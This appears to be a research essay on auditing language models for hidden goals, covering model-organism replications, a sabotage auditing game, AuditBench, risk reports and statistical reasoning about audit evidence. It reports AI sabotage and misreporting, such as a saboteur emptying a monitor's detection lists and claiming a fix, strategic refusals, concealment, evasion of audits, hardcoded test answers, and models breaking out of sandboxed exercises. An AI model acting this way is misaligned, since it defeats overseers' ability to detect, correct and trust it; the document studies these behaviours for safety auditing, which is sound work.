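The original model is not public, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a similar one from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains a model to prefer one of two answers, in this case the one that exploited more biases. They then tested the model on 100 prompts for each of five trained biases and the five held-out ones. The preference training made it exploit both kinds more often, which is evidence of a general aim and not just a set of trained habits.

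The researchers also made a version that learned only by imitating the high-scoring answers, and it did not extend its behaviour to the held-out biases in the same way. Both versions had read the same documents, so finding those documents would have given an auditor the same reason to suspect each version, and only tests of the finished models could have distinguished them. Of all these exercises, this one gives the strongest support for strict separation.

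Other results from the replication are less encouraging for an auditor who has only the finished model. After the researchers trained the replication model not to confess, an automated interrogator got almost no admissions from it, even when the interrogator knew the secret. Marks and colleagues had found that their model revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about the assistant in the third person, but both methods essentially failed on the replication.

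The researchers did find one component of the model's activations that was active when the model exploited a bias, whether it was stating a country's population or recommending a film, which suggests a shared mechanism. In the original Llama model, however, the same component responded mainly to technical and scientific text, so an auditor could easily have labelled it "chemistry". Part of the evidence for the better interpretation was that the component also responded to the invented documents. The researchers ran no auditing game and say they are unsure whether finding this component would have led a team to the objective.

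### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Anthropic uses its models to write code and conduct research inside the company, where a hostile model could do a lot of damage. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested whether a light version of the company's usual pre-release audit would detect such a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*).

The researchers started with a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had information about Anthropic's internal work. To produce training examples, they told this variant to sabotage such work and let it plan in private. They then removed the instruction and the planning from the examples and trained new models on the rest. They trained two of the three saboteurs on examples of subtle sabotage and the third on examples of flagrant sabotage. One of the first two was also trained on documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic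 after seeing it behave unethically. The researchers did not train any of the three to evade auditors. The two benign models were the variant itself and a version trained on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs, and he classified them all correctly. He put the probability that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model.

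Some of the evidence was about as direct as evidence of a goal can be. One saboteur had to repair a monitoring service that kept running out of memory. The saboteur emptied the lists of phrases the service used to detect deception and self-preservation, then reported that the service was fixed. Another refused an employee's unauthorised order to release a model. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the saboteur's favour, but the saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and that refusing might earn it more freedom if the situation was a test.

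The 97% should be interpreted with care because the organisers had made three of the five models saboteurs. An auditor who started from that rate, 60%, and finished at 97% would have found evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 22. Evidence of the same strength would raise a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 to only about 2%. An auditor who didn't know how many saboteurs to expect would still know that the organisers had probably included some.

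The evidence was almost certainly stronger than that calculation implies. The auditor reported *more* than 97% confidence, and a benign model would very rarely both disable a safety monitor and misreport doing so. In separate tests, the benign models never committed sabotage that a mistake could not explain. So for these saboteurs, the audit evidence probably could have settled the verdict from almost any starting probability. However, the auditor's stated confidence in the game does not carry over to a model from ordinary training.

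The audit did less to clear the benign models. In one transcript, a benign model acting as a monitor gave a plainly false and misleading report, and a real audit would have followed up such warning signs. The human auditor was also essential, because the automated auditor alone identified only the flagrant saboteur. It had usually scored the incriminating transcripts from the other two saboteurs correctly, but those scores had little effect on an average over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed some erratic misbehaviour. The human auditor found the incriminating transcripts by reading those with the highest scores.

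All of this concerned models that made little effort to hide. The researchers expect it to be much harder to catch a model that does slightly worse work than it could, since each instance would look like an honest mistake. They also warn that a model might behave well whenever it recognises an audit, or commit sabotage only when it is certain it is not being audited.

### AuditBench

Five models are too few to compare methods, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 for AuditBench. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing programs that contain the expected answers to impossible test cases. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, in one of two ways. The milder one trains the model to imitate answers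 that don't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalises confessions.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. They repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

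| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that the auditor began, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

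Most of the improvement came from the helper model. Without it, the first three tools performed no better than ordinary chat. Steering hurt performance because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

How a model was trained mattered as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. It succeeded in only 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. The best tool reached 86.6% on the first group. On the second, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

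These success rates don't measure how often agents reach the correct verdict. An agent that lists ten possibilities, one of them right, has made a useful discovery but has not chosen one as its verdict. Every model in the benchmark also had a planted behaviour, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate for clean models, which is needed to calculate a likelihood ratio for a positive finding.

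They do give some idea of how little a clean result may mean. Suppose auditors think there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain hidden behaviour, and their method never gives false alarms. If the method detects the behaviour 51.3% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 11%. With a detection rate of 22.2%, the probability falls only to about 16%, and with a rate of 86.6% it falls to about 3%. To know which detection rate applies, the auditors need to know how a model would have acquired the behaviour. So even if they keep theories of training out of the prior, they still need one to judge how far a clean result should lower the probability.

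Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often had the right evidence but failed to see what it meant. For the models that wrote expected answers into their programs, the sparse autoencoder pointed to components for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. They conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right one.

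If so, strict separation loses less than it seems to, since a selection argument could suggest the hypothesis and the audit evidence could settle whether it is true. This is plausible for habits like flattery, which anyone can recognise after a few conversations. It is much less plausible when the question is whether a model earns reward for its own sake or as part of a scheme, because both motives can produce the same behaviour, even when auditors know exactly what to look for.

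### Confidence in the goals of released models

Nobody can check a verdict on a released model against the organisers' answer. The closest thing to a full verdict of this kind in 2026 is Anthropic's February *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, which counts training incentives among its prior expectations. Based on the alignment assessment, the report rules out, with "high but not perfect confidence", dangerous goals that the model pursues consistently across situations. Its confidence is lower for bad goals that appear only in particular circumstances.

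In the same report, Anthropic writes that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough for a definitive assessment "on the basis of studying the model in isolation". It compares this to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in humans. Anthropic therefore also relies on what the model can do, how it was trained, and how earlier models behaved.

The argument from capability is that a clean audit is stronger evidence when the model is bad at hiding things. It doesn't depend on any claim about what training selects. In one test, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to work only on its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. If a model this bad at hiding had something to hide, it would probably slip up somewhere in a long audit. However, the test relied on instructions rather than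 special training to bring out this ability, so it may have underestimated it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, accepts most of Anthropic's case in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the risk of catastrophe is very low, but is uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from the assessment. It thinks the model may recognise artificial scenarios, and it lists cases of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught.

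METR also objects that Anthropic never says what kind or rate of misbehaviour would be compatible with dangerous goals and what would not. The report describes what the auditors saw but not how probable it would have been if the model had been a schemer, which is one of the two probabilities a reader needs to calculate a likelihood ratio.

The reviewers add that they were more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Public use shows how the finished model behaves, so it counts as audit evidence, but this evidence comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model.

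Later events gave METR's doubts some support. Anthropic has since assessed four incidents, separate from the one the UK AI Security Institute reported, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. One involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, before the February risk report, but Anthropic did not find the transcript until August. The company says its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tested models in an exercise that had no legitimate solution and showed mixed signs of being simulated and real.

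The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic took this at face value. Anthropic later changed the clues the model saw and reran it from various points in the transcript. When the environment looked more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous.

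Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned exercise. It based this mainly on the model's actions and written reasoning, supplemented by the reruns, follow-up questions and readings of the model's internal workings. Anthropic also looked for a cause in the training and found no definitive one. If the training tasks had directly rewarded biased reasoning, one would expect the tendency to grow during reinforcement learning, but it did not.

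This is a good example of audit evidence improving on both a model's own account and a guess about its training. But the investigators had a known incident to work from, whereas a pre-release auditor has to find the situation that produces the misconduct. In the system card for its next models, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low, citing increased uncertainty after the incidents. The incidents weakened the assumption that an audit would have noticed consistent dangerous goals. The verdict on such goals may still be right, since recklessness in pursuing an assigned task is a different fault.

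### What planted goals leave out

The organisers of an auditing game decide how many of its models have bad goals. Three of the five models in the sabotage game had one, as did the only model in the game run by Marks and colleagues and every model in AuditBench. To set a prior, an auditor needs to know how often ordinary training produces a schemer, which these proportions don't measure.

The games also don't establish how often an audit would miss a goal that nobody planted. Even if natural saboteurs were exactly like the trained ones, the sabotage game would be too small to measure this, because an audit that caught only 37% of such models would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty.

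Natural goals may also differ from planted ones, and it is unclear which would be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of the kind used in AuditBench changes a small and readable part of a network, so a goal that emerged more diffusely could be harder to detect. But Marks and colleagues needed intensive extra training to stop their model from confessing its objective, and a model with a naturally acquired goal might not hide it so well.

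The organisers' answer can be doubtful too. They know what they trained a model to do, but not necessarily whether it acquired the intended goal, as the two versions in the replication show. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore confirmed that each AuditBench model displayed its intended behaviour before asking an agent to find it. Organisers of an auditing game thus rely on what they know about the model's training to decide which behaviour to check for, and they test the finished model to confirm that the training worked.

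Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 describes one exercise that came closer to natural conditions. Researchers trained four variants of Claude Sonnet 4 to be subtly misaligned, using realistic versions of the company's normal training. The automated audit rated all four as less aligned than the corresponding comparison models, and a brief manual review found deception serious enough to trigger a major investigation. The reviewers also found some concerning behaviour in the comparison models because of how the researchers had trained them, but less than in the misaligned variants.

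This is better evidence about what misalignment looks like when it arises from something like ordinary training. But the researchers arranged for the training to go wrong, so the exercise cannot show how often training goes wrong by itself. An auditor has to judge that from the training of the model in question or from experience with earlier models.

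## How the choice of hypotheses affects what the results show

Under strict separation, auditors may use selection arguments to decide which goals to test for, on the assumption that their reasons for choosing the tests don't affect what the results show. Statisticians disagree about whether this assumption holds for positive results. It is false for clean results, because an audit can rule out only goals that its tests could have detected.

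### False alarms

Imagine an audit in which every test has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm, independently of the others. If the model has no bad goal, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* tests is

*1 − 0.99ⁿ*

If none of the tested goals is present and each independent test has a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is about 5% for 5 tests and 87% for 200. Auditors who rely on a selection argument might test only the five goals it supports, while auditors with no theory of training might test 200. If each team reports one positive result, it seems natural to take the result from the team that ran five tests more seriously.

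Statisticians call the probability of at least one false alarm across a set of tests the *familywise error rate*. The simplest way to control it is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable familywise rate by the number of tests to set the false-alarm rate for each test. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, apply it to a programme that provided home visits and child care for premature and underweight babies at eight sites. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each site's test, the familywise rate is 34%, and the tests find an effect at seven sites. The correction lowers the rate for each test to about 0.6%, and the tests then find an effect at five.

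The correction reduces false alarms but makes auditors more likely to miss real effects. Auditors who wanted a familywise error rate of 1% over 200 tests would have to hold each test to 0.005%, and they could easily miss a real schemer with a threshold that strict.

### Two views of a positive result

On the *error-statistical* view, which Mayo (2025) defends in *Severe Testing*, the number of tests changes what a positive result shows. Data support a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. In one of Mayo's examples, a researcher's clinical trial finds no benefit from a treatment, so the researcher searches the data by age, education, employment and so on until they find some group of treated patients that did better than the controls. The search would probably find such a group even if the treatment were useless, so finding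 one is poor evidence that the treatment works.

If Mayo is right, the search plan affects the strength of the evidence. A selection argument that cut the list from 200 goals to five would make a positive result more convincing, even if the final report never mentioned the argument.

Many Bayesians reject this because they accept the *likelihood principle*, which holds that data bear on a set of hypotheses only through how probable the data are under each one. On this principle, it doesn't matter how many other hypotheses the auditors tested or whether they thought of this one before or after seeing the data.

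These Bayesians still need protection against false alarms. In *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem*, Scott and Berger (2010) point out that the likelihood ratio between two fixed hypotheses stays the same however many others one adds, so the protection has to come from the priors. They simulated data with ten real effects and tested these alongside a growing number of spurious ones. When they gave every candidate an even chance of being real, the number of false positives rose from none with one spurious candidate to ten with 90. A prior that adjusted to how many candidates seemed real gave no false positives with 90, but it lowered the probability of one of the real effects from 91% to 34%.

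In an audit, the probability that a positive result is correct depends partly on how many goals are on the auditors' list. Suppose the model has at most one of the listed goals, and there is a 20% chance that it has one. Each test detects its goal 90% of the time and gives a false positive 1% of the time. One test is positive and all the others are negative. If the list has five equally probable goals, the probability that the model has the suspected goal is about 82%. If the list has 200, the probability is only about 10%, because each goal started at 0.1% instead of 4%.

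The difference comes entirely from the prior. If the auditors had given the suspected goal a prior of 4% and then added 195 tests for goals they considered almost impossible, its probability would have stayed near 82%. An error statistician would object that an audit with 200 tests was likely to produce at least one false alarm.

Effingham and Price (2017) argue in *Multiple studies and weak evidential defeat* that, for a Bayesian, the mere existence of other tests is irrelevant, but their results may matter. They discuss the philosopher Matthew Kotzen's example of a vat of dice, 1% of which always land on six. Kotzen argues that a die that rolls three sixes in a row has a 69% chance of being loaded, and that rolling another 100,000 dice doesn't change this. Effingham and Price agree, but only because everyone knows what proportion of the dice are loaded. If nobody knew, and about half of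 the 100,000 dice rolled three sixes, the first die would almost certainly be loaded too.

Auditors rarely know what proportion of the goals they test for are real, but they can compare the number of positive results with the number of false alarms they expect. If each test has a 1% false alarm rate, a model with no bad goals should produce about two false alarms in 200 tests. If the auditors get two positive results, chance is a good explanation for both. If they get 20, either many of the results are genuine or the tests give false alarms more often than the auditors thought. A reader who sees only one of the positive results can't tell which case it came from.

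Mayo thinks a low prior is the wrong way to correct for a long search, because the problem is the test's inability to expose errors, not how believable the hypothesis is. Auditors do not have to settle this dispute, since a report that gives every test and its result will serve readers on both sides. But Bayesians correct for the number of hypotheses through the prior, and strict separation keeps the prior out of the verdict. A strict separatist who reports only that a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90 has therefore made no correction, so the report must at least give the number of tests.

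### Clean results

A longer list of tests brings more false alarms, but a shorter one leaves more goals untested. Suppose that before an audit there is a 50% chance that the model has no bad goal, a 30% chance that it has one on the auditors' list, and a 20% chance that it has one not on the list. The audit has a 90% chance of detecting a listed goal, cannot detect an unlisted one, and never gives a false alarm. Suppose also that it finds nothing.

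| | Before the audit | Chance of a clean result | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bad goal | 50% | 100% | 68% |
| Bad goal on the list | 30% | 10% | 4% |
| Bad goal not on the list | 20% | 100% | 27% |

The tests have nearly ruled out the goals they were designed to detect, but the probability that the model has a bad goal is still nearly one in three. Better tests for the same goals would hardly help, since even detecting every listed goal would raise the probability that the model has no bad goal to only 71%. Keeping the 90% detection rate but extending the list to cover half of the missing 20% would raise it to 78%.

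These figures depend on how the 50% chance of a bad goal divides between listed and unlisted goals. If listed goals accounted for 45 percentage points and unlisted goals for 5, the same clean result would leave an 84% chance of no bad goal. The likelihood ratio would also change: a clean result would be about 5.3 times as probable without a bad goal as with one, compared with about 2.2 times under the first division. So a team that used a selection argument only to draw up its list still needs to know how good that argument was to interpret a clean result.

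Mayo reaches a similar conclusion without priors. On her account, failing to find an effect is evidence that it is absent only if the test would probably have found it had it been present. A clean audit is then good evidence against the listed goals but no evidence against the others.

A list can even make auditors worse at noticing what it omits. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave some of their auditing agents summaries of conversations produced by the automated tool Petri, run with its 106 default starting instructions, which mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. Agents with the summaries were better at identifying models that deferred to mistaken users, succeeding in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that had only ordinary chat. But they were worse at identifying models that withheld information to protect animals, succeeding in 37 of 64 runs, compared with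 60 for the chat-only agents. Agents that had read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them asked about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised.

### Goals nobody has thought of

The auditors considered some of the unlisted goals and left them out, while others may never have occurred to anyone. In *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford (2009) argues that the most significant challenge to believing our best scientific theories is our inability to consider every serious alternative to a hypothesis, known as the *problem of unconceived alternatives*. According to *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025), Stanford generalizes from the history of science, across all fields and periods, to the present and future.

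The problem chiefly threatens inference by elimination, in which one rules out every plausible explanation but one. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* describes Stanford as claiming that our best theories in fundamental areas very probably have unconceived rivals at least as plausible on the present evidence. If so, the last explanation may remain because the list of candidates was too short. An auditor also reasons by elimination when they rule out scheming and several kinds of fitness-seeking and conclude that the model has the goal its developers intended.

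Positive results have the same weakness. Mayo gives the example of someone who sees a white swan and compares two hypotheses, that all swans are black and that 90% of them are white. The observation refutes the first, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the second is infinite, but the observation rules out almost no other percentages. Similarly, an auditor may find that a result is 40 times as probable for a reward-seeker as for a model with the intended goal, even though a third kind of model would explain the result better than either.

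Elimination works in many ordinary cases. A mechanic can find out why a car will not start by checking a short list of causes, because mechanics have repaired many cars and learned what was wrong with them. Auditors have very few confirmed cases to learn from, so they have less reason to trust their lists.

However, an auditor can detect a goal without having thought of it first. A schemer that wants paperclips and one that wants something no human has imagined would both have reason to behave differently when they thought nobody was watching, so the same test could expose either. The greater danger is a situation that nobody thought to test, such as the cybersecurity exercises that surprised Anthropic.

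Selection arguments can also reduce the problem by leading auditors to consider hypotheses they might miss if they looked only at behavior. For example, someone who knew only how a chatbot behaved would be unlikely to guess that it cared about its training algorithm.

### Counting the same facts twice

In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave model of light for a French Academy of Sciences prize on diffraction, the spreading of light around obstacles. The model gave the correct pattern for light passing a straight edge, but most of the judges favoured particle models and remained unconvinced. One of them, Siméon Poisson, worked out that the model implied a bright spot at the centre of a circular disk's shadow, which seemed absurd. François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot, and the judges gave Fresnel the prize.

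In *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses*, Giere argues that the judges were right to treat the two results differently. Fresnel would not have considered any model that failed for straight edges, so his model was almost certain to agree with that pattern whether or not it was correct. The spot had played no part in his choice, and a false model would probably have got it wrong. If Fresnel had secretly known about the spot and designed his model to produce it, Arago's experiment would not have been a good test, though it would have looked like one.

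Giere uses the case to argue that the way a scientist selects a hypothesis can affect how likely a false one is to pass the test. He is opposing a common reading of the distinction between discovery and justification, on which the test began with Poisson's calculation and nothing earlier matters. His argument is a good reason for an audit report to include some of the history of its hypotheses. Suppose an auditor reads 2,000 transcripts, notices six that praise Norwegian shipping, and proposes that the model is secretly loyal to Norway's shipowners. Those six transcripts are poor confirmation, because the auditor would have proposed some other loyalty if a different six had stood out.

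Training data can mislead auditors in a similar way. Faulty tests in the coding model's training data may lead its auditors to consider reward-seeking and, if the selection argument is sound, to raise their prior from 1% to 20%. They would be mistaken to then count the faulty tests again as evidence that confirms reward-seeking. The first update multiplies the odds by about 25, and repeating it would raise the probability to about 86% before anyone has tested the model.

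In a method called empirical Bayes, statisticians deliberately use the same data twice, first to estimate the prior and then to update it. Scott and Berger think the method has many virtues, but they prove that a common version can give a probability of 1 to the hypothesis that none of the candidate effects is real, or to the hypothesis that all of them are, even when the data support that hypothesis only slightly better than the next best.

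Strict separation keeps training data out of the verdict, so auditors can't count it twice. They could also avoid double counting by writing down where each fact enters the calculation and using it only there.

### What auditors can do about it

The best protection against false alarms is to confirm a suspicion with fresh data. The biases that Marks and colleagues held out of training could serve this purpose. Auditors of a language model can also usually generate new transcripts far more easily than a doctor can recruit new patients. If they repeat every positive test and accept only results that are positive both times, the chance of a false alarm on each goal falls from 1% to 0.01%. Over 200 goals, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 87% to about 2%. The chance of detecting a real goal also falls, from 90% to 81%.

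This arithmetic is correct only if the two results are independent. A model that misunderstood an instruction the first time will probably misunderstand it again, so the second test should use a different scenario. Poisson's example suggests asking a sceptic to design that test.

Auditors can also fix their confirmatory tests in advance, including the number of runs and what will count as a positive result. US law already requires people running clinical trials to specify beforehand the outcomes they will measure. Without such a plan, an auditor comparing a model's behaviour with and without apparent monitoring could keep adding runs until the difference looked significant. Mayo cites a standard result that someone who keeps sampling this way is certain to find a significant difference eventually, even if there is no real one. Bayesians who accept the likelihood principle deny that the stopping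 plan changes what the data show, but they lose little by having one.

Fixing the whole audit in advance would be a mistake, because auditors need to be free to follow up surprises. A plan also doesn't help auditors detect goals that it leaves out. Blinded grading has a similar limit, since graders can only grade the scenarios that someone has built.

Auditors should spend part of their time on searches not guided by any theory of training, so that their results are clean. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Agents limited to ordinary chat rarely discovered this. Other agents used a tool that had the model write the user's messages. The model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agents to compare how it treated people from different companies. These agents identified the behaviour in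 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The auditor in the sabotage game of Treutlein and colleagues missed a similar opportunity. When somebody gave one of the saboteurs just the words "The next time I'm deployed", it continued the sentence by describing a plan to insert security flaws into Anthropic's work.

Open-ended searching takes time away from testing for the listed goals, but it can be worthwhile. In the clean audit example, suppose it lowers the detection rate for listed goals from 90% to 80% and raises the rate for unlisted goals from zero to 30%. A clean result then leaves a 71% chance that there is no bad goal, the same as perfect tests for the listed goals alone would give. Open-ended searches will also turn up more meaningless oddities, so it is especially important to confirm their results with fresh data.

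Finally, auditors should publish a list of what they did not test. Giere notes that Arago's experiment could have revealed only those faults in Fresnel's model that affected diffraction. The model had another fault, which was that it used a kind of wave that could not explain polarisation. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own methods. Subtly poor work might show only in a model's average performance, and they had not seen their automated auditors investigate this effectively.

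Nobody can list the goals that nobody has thought of, but auditors can list the situations, abilities and kinds of behaviour they left out.
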